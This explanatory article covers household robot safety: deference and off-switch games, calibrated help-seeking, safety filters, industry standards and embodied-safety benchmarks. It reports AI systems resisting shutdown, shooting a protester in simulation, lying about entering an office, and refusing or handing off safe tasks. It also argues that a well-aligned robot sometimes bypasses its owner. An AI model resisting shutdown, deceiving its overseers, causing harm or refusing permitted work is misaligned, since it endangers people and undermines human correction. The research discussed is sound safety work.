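If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which program it has. On the old system, running the program is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On the new one it is worth 2, so they agree. The overall average is 1.

The assistant can do better by running the old-system program immediately and waiting for the person's decision only with the other program. The person can then infer from the wait that the program needs the new system and decide correctly, which raises the average to 7/4. So an assistant with exactly the right goal, working for a perfectly rational person, should act without waiting for that person half the time.

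If the assistant could report which program it had, always waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues proved that full reporting always makes complete deference one of the best strategies. But smaller improvements can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the person more detail about the version raised the average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but made the assistant wait less often. In another case, letting the assistant send one more kind of message changed it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

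These games have a single decision and no penalty for asking. They also assume that both players have the same goal, so bypassing the person is good for the person. Outside the game, nobody can be sure that the goals match. Suppose the owner says "stop" from across the room while the robot's wrist camera shows the wine glass slipping. The owner would want the robot to put the glass down first, but can't tell from that distance whether the robot is carrying on for this reason or because its goal is wrong. The robot should at least say what it has seen.

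### Making deference a goal of its own

One reply to these objections is to stop relying on a robot's doubt to make it defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes five separate objectives, ranked in strict order: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the surroundings, and doing the task. Because of this ranking, no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. A robot built this way would wait even if it were 99% confident.

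If the robot's confidence is justified, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time loses 0.9 points, because waiting is worth 8.9 and acting alone 9.8. If the robot is right only 60% of the time, deferring gains 3 points. Deference is therefore better on average when the chance that the robot is overconfident in this way is above about 23%, and that threshold is lower if the bad outcome is worse than −10. For anything involving scalding water or a small child, strict deference to a competent adult seems worth the small loss when the robot is right.

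Other proposals change the goal or the training. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into a version that accepts updates. An agent with the converted goal neither prevents its shutdown button from being pressed nor causes it to be pressed. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from reward when to act and when to ask, and the off-switch game is the special case in which the person always checks. Paul Christiano has argued that this kind of training could be self-correcting. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains his argument, if training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, it may tend to return to corrigibility. No experiment or proof has settled whether this happens.

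A robot's trained deference is itself a learned goal, so it can fail in new settings as other learned goals do. A robot may also fail to stop because it handles language badly, as OpenVLA did with prohibitions.

There is little evidence from robots. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot sometimes resisted shutdown and that, in simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that similar results from software agents aren't strong evidence of self-preservation. The cause matters to engineers fixing the behaviour, but a robot that fails to stop is dangerous to a person standing next to it whatever the cause.

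### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

The owner in the dinner-table example has left the room, so the robot has to recognise when to ask. The earlier calculation of a question's value needed a probability for each possible reward function. A robot that plans with a language model has only the model's confidence in each option, which may be badly wrong.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical method called conformal prediction to turn unreliable confidence into a rule with a known failure rate. Their system, KnowNo, works like this:

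1. Engineers collect a calibration set, typically 400 scenarios that resemble those the robot will face. For each one, the language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and a person marks the correct answer.
2. The model gives its confidence in each option. The engineers record its confidence in the correct one.
3. They choose a success rate, such as 85%, and sort the 400 recorded numbers from highest to lowest. The threshold is the number in position 0.85 × 401, rounded up, which is the 341st.
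4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at or above the threshold.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person for help.

Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the owner has said "put the glass away". The model gives 0.50 to the dishwasher, 0.32 to the side of the sink and less than 0.20 to everything else. Two options are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the owner means. If the dishwasher had scored 0.85 and the side of the sink 0.08, the robot would have put the glass in the dishwasher without asking.

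The guarantee requires the new scenario to come from the same source as the calibration scenarios. The new scenario's correct option is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the first 341 is 341/401, or 85%. This holds however unreliable the model's confidence is, but a robot with a worse model asks more often because more options are above the threshold. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration example by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

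In 50 trials, a real robot arm used KnowNo to sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. It succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But with KnowNo it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method without calibration needed help at 72% of steps to do about as well.

The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene completely, that the robot can carry out any step it chooses, and that people answer correctly. It also counts every failure equally, so a robot could meet an 85% target even if most of its failures were dangerous, such as putting metal bowls in the microwave, rather than minor, such as choosing the wrong shelf.

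### Asking less often and at better moments

Asking too often, as KnowNo does, is a common problem. *CoFineLLM* (2025) attributes it partly to training language models without regard to uncertainty and applying conformal prediction only afterwards. It instead trains the model to leave fewer options above the threshold while keeping the guarantee. Deciding when to ask is also difficult for policies that output movements, because they make many small, connected decisions rather than one choice from a list. *INSIGHT* (2025) found that a VLA's uncertainty about its own outputs could help decide when to ask, especially if a second network tracked how that uncertainty changed over time. Conformal prediction was less suitable for this and served mainly as a baseline.

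A robot may also understand a request but be unable to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates this problem from uncertainty about what the person wants. The robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a world model, and has a vision-language model describe the results. Conformal prediction then narrows a list made up of these descriptions and "none of the above". If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and show it what to do, and later trains on the correction.

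The team calibrated the system on 80 scenarios with a target of 85%. When a real arm was given ambiguous instructions, asking questions led to three more successes in 20 trials than an earlier method that always picked a movement. When the arm put a cup in a bin, people had to help with about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they chose when to step in and 16% when the robot asked because several policies disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step because answering is much easier than steering an arm.

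In November, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrated a VLA's requests against success at whole tasks. A small network predicts how far the VLA's next movement will be from an expert's, and the robot asks when the prediction exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the team runs complete tasks at many settings, keeps those with few enough failures to pass a statistical test, and picks the one that asks least. The averages over four groups of simulated tasks were:

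| Model | Success without help | Success with help | Decisions at which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| π0-FAST, asking at random | 62.8% | 65.5% | 49.0% |

The last two rows show that the timing of requests matters more than their number. At the same request rate, random requests gained 2.7 points and calibrated ones 9.2. The success rates met the chosen targets in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, but some targets were low. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST requested help at 66% of decisions and still failed 57% of the time. The expert was another trained policy, so the results don't account for a person tiring of answering.

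A person might. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes the effort of asking and checking. In its simplest case, a robot that knows its plan would be harmful unless corrected should ask only if

b × (harm avoided − cost of checking) > cost of asking

where b is the probability that the person will really check. If the harm is 10 points and the two costs are 1 point each, asking is worthwhile when b is above 1/9. An owner who taps "yes" without looking nine times out of ten falls just below that, and a robot that interrupts at half its decisions could easily teach its owner to do so. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) has a robot learn from past interventions when help is likely to be useful, taking the operator's expertise into account. This brings back the off-switch game's lesson that the value of deferring depends on who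 is at the switch.

Calibration also can't make a robot ask about something it never considers, such as keeping the drawing. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests requests for help when safety is at stake.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

In the off-switch game, switching off always has a payoff of 0. That is reasonable for an industrial arm bolted to the floor, because the arm stops moving when the emergency stop cuts the power. But a humanoid needs power to stay upright. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) explains that cutting the power makes it collapse, possibly onto someone. Engineers therefore have the robot move to a neutral position, such as standing with its arms at its sides, and then they attach it to a harness before turning it off. Even this can be unsafe if the floor is slippery, people are close by or the robot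 is holding something.

Researchers at the university and Siemens used simulations to find the conditions in which a humanoid can stop safely. They used these findings to build PRISM, a monitor that warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely. Siemens demonstrated it on a humanoid a little over four feet tall. One of the researchers, Yifan Sun, said robots could eventually use the monitor themselves to avoid such situations or spend less time in them.

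*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, since the best response to a shutdown request may vary. If a humanoid is holding a glass of wine above a laptop when its owner says "stop", lowering its arms could tip the wine over the keyboard. It would do better to move the glass clear of the laptop, put it down and then stop. But engineers who let a robot finish a movement before it obeys have to decide which movements qualify, and they must prevent a robot with the wrong goal from adding others.

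## Should physical safety rest on the robot's judgement or on limits outside it?

A robot that has misunderstood its owner can still be fairly harmless if it can't move fast, press hard or come close to anyone. Factories have relied on this for decades. An arm that spray-paints cars usually has no way to detect people, so engineers put it behind a fence and make it stop when someone opens the gate. A household robot has to share a kitchen with a family, but its developers can still limit its speed and force, and how close it comes to people, using separate software and hardware that work the same way whatever the robot is trying to do. Or they can rely on the robot to recognise and avoid danger using its own models.

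### The case for outside limits

Inferred rewards, trained policies and interpreted instructions all sometimes go wrong. At 99% reliability, the robot that Rachman and colleagues imagine makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Most would be no worse than a dropped fork. But if one mistake in 1,000 could injure someone, the robot would make a dangerous one about every ten days.

To reduce this to one in 27 years by improving the policy alone, engineers would have to cut its mistakes from one movement in 100 to one in 100,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 movements without a mistake, and they would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the policy. A separate limit that stops 99.9% of the dangerous mistakes would achieve the same result and be much easier to test, because the distance an arm needs to brake doesn't depend on what its policy has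 learned about laptops.

Safety engineers already hold such limits to strict standards. ISO 13849-1, for example, grades machines' safety functions by how rarely they fail. Performance level d, a common requirement for robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Jindal and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually meet similar standards. According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), researchers at Penn Engineering, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argued in *Science Robotics* in April that efforts to align AI with human values fall well short of what robots need.

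### Control barrier functions

Engineers can write an outside limit as a control barrier function. They choose a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The robot must then satisfy this condition at every moment:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h is changing, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall at all. A robot that always meets the condition has

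h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

The right-hand side never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in a safe situation stays in one.

Suppose the robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from people. Then h is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m. With α = 1 per second and a person who is standing still, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | h | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | Approach at up to 1 m/s |
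| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Come no closer |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | Back away at 0.1 m/s or more |

A robot that started 1.5 m away and always approached at the maximum speed would be 0.87 m away after one second, 0.64 m after two and 0.55 m after three, and it would never reach 0.5 m.

None of this needs to be built into the policy. A small program called a safety filter takes each command from the policy and sends the motors the closest command that meets the condition. If the policy orders the arm to move at 0.6 m/s towards a child 0.7 m away and 0.3 m/s to the side, the filter cuts the speed towards the child to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can keep working.

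The guarantee holds only if the robot can move as the filter requires. With α = 1, a robot that follows the limit from 1.5 m away has to brake at 1 m/s², which is gentle. With α = 5, it could approach at 5 m/s from the same distance but would have to brake at 25 m/s², far beyond what most robots can manage. People also move. If a child 0.7 m away runs towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.8 m/s, which it can't do if there is a table behind it.

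### Speed, distance and force in safety standards

The standards for industrial robots deal with moving people by assuming the worst. Under a method called speed and separation monitoring, described in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, the robot must keep enough distance to stop before a person who walks towards it can reach it. The required distance is the sum of:

- how far the person could walk while the robot reacts and brakes
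- how far the robot moves before it starts to brake
- how far it moves while braking
- a margin for errors in measuring where both of them are

If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. With a margin of 0.2 m, a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds needs a distance of 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. If the robot slows to 0.25 m/s, it needs only about 0.51 m. It can therefore slow down as someone approaches and stop only if they come closer still.

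If the robot took one second longer to notice a person, the required distance at 1 m/s would grow from 1.09 m to 3.69 m, which is more than many kitchens allow. This is a good reason to use a simple laser scanner to detect people rather than a large model that interprets video.

A robot can't keep its distance when it has to hand someone a plate. For contact, the specification limits force and pressure instead, with different limits for different parts of the body. Slowing down also helps, because a 5 kg arm carries 2.5 joules of energy at 1 m/s but one-sixteenth as much at 0.25 m/s. But the limits came from tests of when pressure becomes painful to healthy adults, and a household robot may touch a baby or the owner's frail parent. The danger also depends on what the robot is holding, since a push that would be harmless from a padded gripper could cause a deep wound if the gripper held a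 knife.

### Safe sets learned inside a world model

Distance is easy to write as a formula, but "about to spill the wine" isn't. Engineers can instead have a robot learn which situations are safe, using a world model. They label recorded situations as failures or not, and train a network to give each encoded situation z a score, ℓ(z), which is negative if the wine has spilled. A second network then learns a value that looks ahead:

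V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V the robot can reach with its next action

V is positive only if the robot can still avoid failure for as long as the forecast runs. Suppose the glass is upright but the arm is swinging it so fast that even the best braking would spill wine. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ might be +1. But if the best available action leads to a situation with a value of −1, V is −1 and the robot is already outside the safe set.

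A filter can use V much as the earlier filter used h. It predicts the result of the policy's next action and lets the action through if the predicted value is comfortably above zero. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest value. The second network can train inside the world model, as Dreamer's policies do.

The drawback of a learned limit is that it depends on what the robot has learned. Someone has to supply examples of spills, which are scarce. If the world model wrongly predicts that a movement is harmless, the filter will let it through. Planners that search through thousands of plans tend to find such errors, and a policy trained with the filter in place might find them too. A distance sensor is therefore the safer choice for preventing bruises. But there may be no sensor that measures the right thing to keep wine out of a keyboard, and in that case an imperfect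 learned limit is probably better than none.

### The case for judgement

If a toddler asks for a drink, a robot could approach slowly, stay within every limit on force and still hand the child a mug of scalding coffee. Requiring a minimum distance from people wouldn't prevent this, because engineers have to relax that limit for handovers. The same movement would be fine with a cup of milk. Researchers use the term "semantic safety" for avoiding harms like this, which depend on what things are and mean.

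Limits on movement also can't make a robot help. One of the scenarios from Jindal and colleagues comes from a hospital report about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A robot standing still across the room would satisfy any limit on speed, distance and force. The suggested action is to tell the grandmother at once, which requires a model that recognises the pill and the danger.

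An engineer could write rules about coffee and pills, but nobody can list every kind of household accident. Jindal and colleagues describe these accidents as having a "long tail", meaning that there are a great many kinds, each of them rare. A model trained on text and images has already learned something about most of them, but it is unclear whether it uses this knowledge reliably enough for safety to depend on it.

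### What ASIMOV-2.0 measured

Jindal's team at Google DeepMind built a test called ASIMOV-2.0 from the injury records of about 100 American hospitals, which report some 500,000 injuries a year. The team took short descriptions from 2023 and balanced the types of injury. One model then turned each description into a new scenario with a possible action, and another could give feedback on the result until it was clear and close to the original report. Five people answered the questions about each scenario, and the team dropped the scenarios on which they disagreed, leaving 319 in text.

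The team also used the video generator Veo 3 to make 287 clips, five to ten seconds long, in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. A third part paired each of 164 images with a physical limit. For example, a robot that can lift 10 kg with each arm, and nothing over 20 kg, has to point to the objects it can safely pick up.

They tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of September 2025:

| Task | Result |
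|---|---|
| Choose the most likely injury from four, in text | 92.3% correct, average of the three largest models |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | 74% correct, top models |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct, top models |
| Name the last moment to intervene in a video, to within 0.5 seconds | 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
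| Point only to objects that meet the physical limit | Broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

Scores fell as the tasks came closer to what a robot does. GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower. Smaller models, which could run quickly on the robot itself, generally did worse than large ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about when to intervene were off by an average of 0.75 seconds, and an answer that late would miss the last chance to intervene.

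Failures on physical limits often involved the robot's own body, such as which shapes its gripper can hold. These may be fairly easy to fix. The team trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 examples that listed every object in a picture and marked each as allowed or not before pointing. Reinforcement learning then penalised any point that landed on a forbidden object. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the others, and its written reasoning was half as long. However, the training examples came from the same process as the test, so this result doesn't show how well the model would do in a real kitchen.

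### Google DeepMind's newer systems

In July 2026 the company added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a reasoning model in charge of a VLA. Parada says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person to step in when it is unsure. This test is closer to the dinner table than a multiple-choice question about injuries is, because the reasoning model has to catch a bad order before the arm moves.

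Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions and at detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid when someone was close and resumed work only after they had left. Industrial standards call for the same behaviour, but here it depends on a model's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the same feature in version 1.5 "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company bans safety-critical uses of ER 2, so developers who need a dependable stop still have to build one themselves.

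The headline safety figure from the November launch of Gemini Robotics 2.5 doesn't measure how safely the new VLA moves. It comes from a set of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones, which Google DeepMind released with the model. Gemini 4 Argon, a different Google model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for ER 2, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The 96% success rate from a pilot in two Mercedes-Benz factories doesn't measure safe movement either. It measures how well a humanoid run by ER and the VLA together sorted metal brackets, and the company didn't disclose the number of attempts.

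### From describing a hazard to avoiding it

In early tests, models controlling simulated robots rarely refused dangerous instructions. In *SafeAgentBench*, a 2024 test with 450 hazardous household tasks, they refused 5–10% of the tasks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), notes that many agents could perceive a hazard but didn't make a safe plan in response.

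Current models are much better at refusing than earlier ones, but they are still better at noticing risks than at acting on them. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in November on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a short sequence of images. Most of the single images appeared in several tasks, each with a different instruction. The model had to choose a type of response (such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or going ahead with precautions), explain the risk and say what the robot should do next. An answer counted as fully correct only if all the parts that applied were right.

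Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on the single-image tasks and 61.5% on the sequences. It never simply went ahead with a harmful request. The difficult cases were acceptable tasks that needed precautions, like the one with the wine glass. Out of every 100 such sequences, Claude chose to take precautions in about 69, also identified the risk in 64, and also proposed adequate handling in 51. Even when it had identified the risk, its plan was inadequate 20.2% of the time, compared with 27.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The marking was fairly lenient, since a plan could count as adequate with half of the necessary precautions.

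The same models were often too cautious. Claude did not give a plain go-ahead for 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks, and it handed 22.2% of fixable failures to a person. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, its overall score on sequences doubled, but the share of fixable failures it handed to a person rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

These answers were written responses to generated pictures, so no robot acted on them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. In control of the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers worked with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and designed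 the situations to expose failures, so the rates don't predict what would happen in homes. Still, the contrast suggests that a good score on written questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it controls a robot. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that models controlling real arms explicitly refused only 22 of 300 hazardous requests in tests of deliberate misuse.

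Judgement also varies from model to model. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package using a simulated robot that also carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. That is reassuring, but a model that shoots once in 12 runs would still get through 30 runs without a shooting about 7% of the time. If an engineer locked the trigger, nobody would need to estimate that rate.

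### Using both

Most developers combine the two. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the dominant design as one in which a language or vision-language model plans and lower-level controllers carry out each skill within safety limits. Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

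Combining the robot's judgement with an outside limit helps more when the two fail independently. If a model misses one danger in ten and a distance limit also misses one in ten, together they miss one in 100, as long as their failures are unrelated. But if both use the same camera to detect people, a tea towel hanging over it makes both fail. Developers therefore gain more from adding a different kind of sensor than from adding a second model that watches the same video.

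At the dinner table, the layers would cover different things:

| Hazard | Limits on speed, distance and force | The model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings towards the child's head | Slow or stop it | May react too late |
| The robot hands the child hot coffee | Allow it | Could refuse |
| The robot carries wine over the laptop | Allow it, unless someone has written or trained a limit for it | Could choose another route, if the VLA follows the order |
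| The robot throws away the drawing | Allow it | Could leave it alone, if it recognises it |
| The child swallows a pill | Have no effect | Could raise the alarm |

Developers also have to decide what happens when the model's judgement conflicts with an outside limit. A sensible rule is that the model may tighten the limit but never loosen it. If the model detects that the robot is carrying boiling water, it could raise the minimum distance from 0.5 m to 1.5 m. It couldn't lower the distance to 0.2 m because it predicts with high confidence that a child will stand still. The drawback is that a robot that has to keep its distance can't catch a toddler who is falling off a chair. But models still get half of the precaution cases wrong, so the rule seems justified, at least where the robot's strength and speed could injure someone.

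Some harms get past both the robot's judgement and the limits outside it. A limit that stops the robot can be dangerous if the robot is a humanoid that needs power to stay upright, or if it is holding a full glass. Other harms have little to do with movement. In experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Engineers could keep a robot out of a room with a map and a locked door, but limiting its motors would not make it report truthfully on what it had done. A robot can also wake a child by stacking plates loudly without breaking any safety standard, and even a model that knows children may be asleep has to guess how much a particular family minds the noise.
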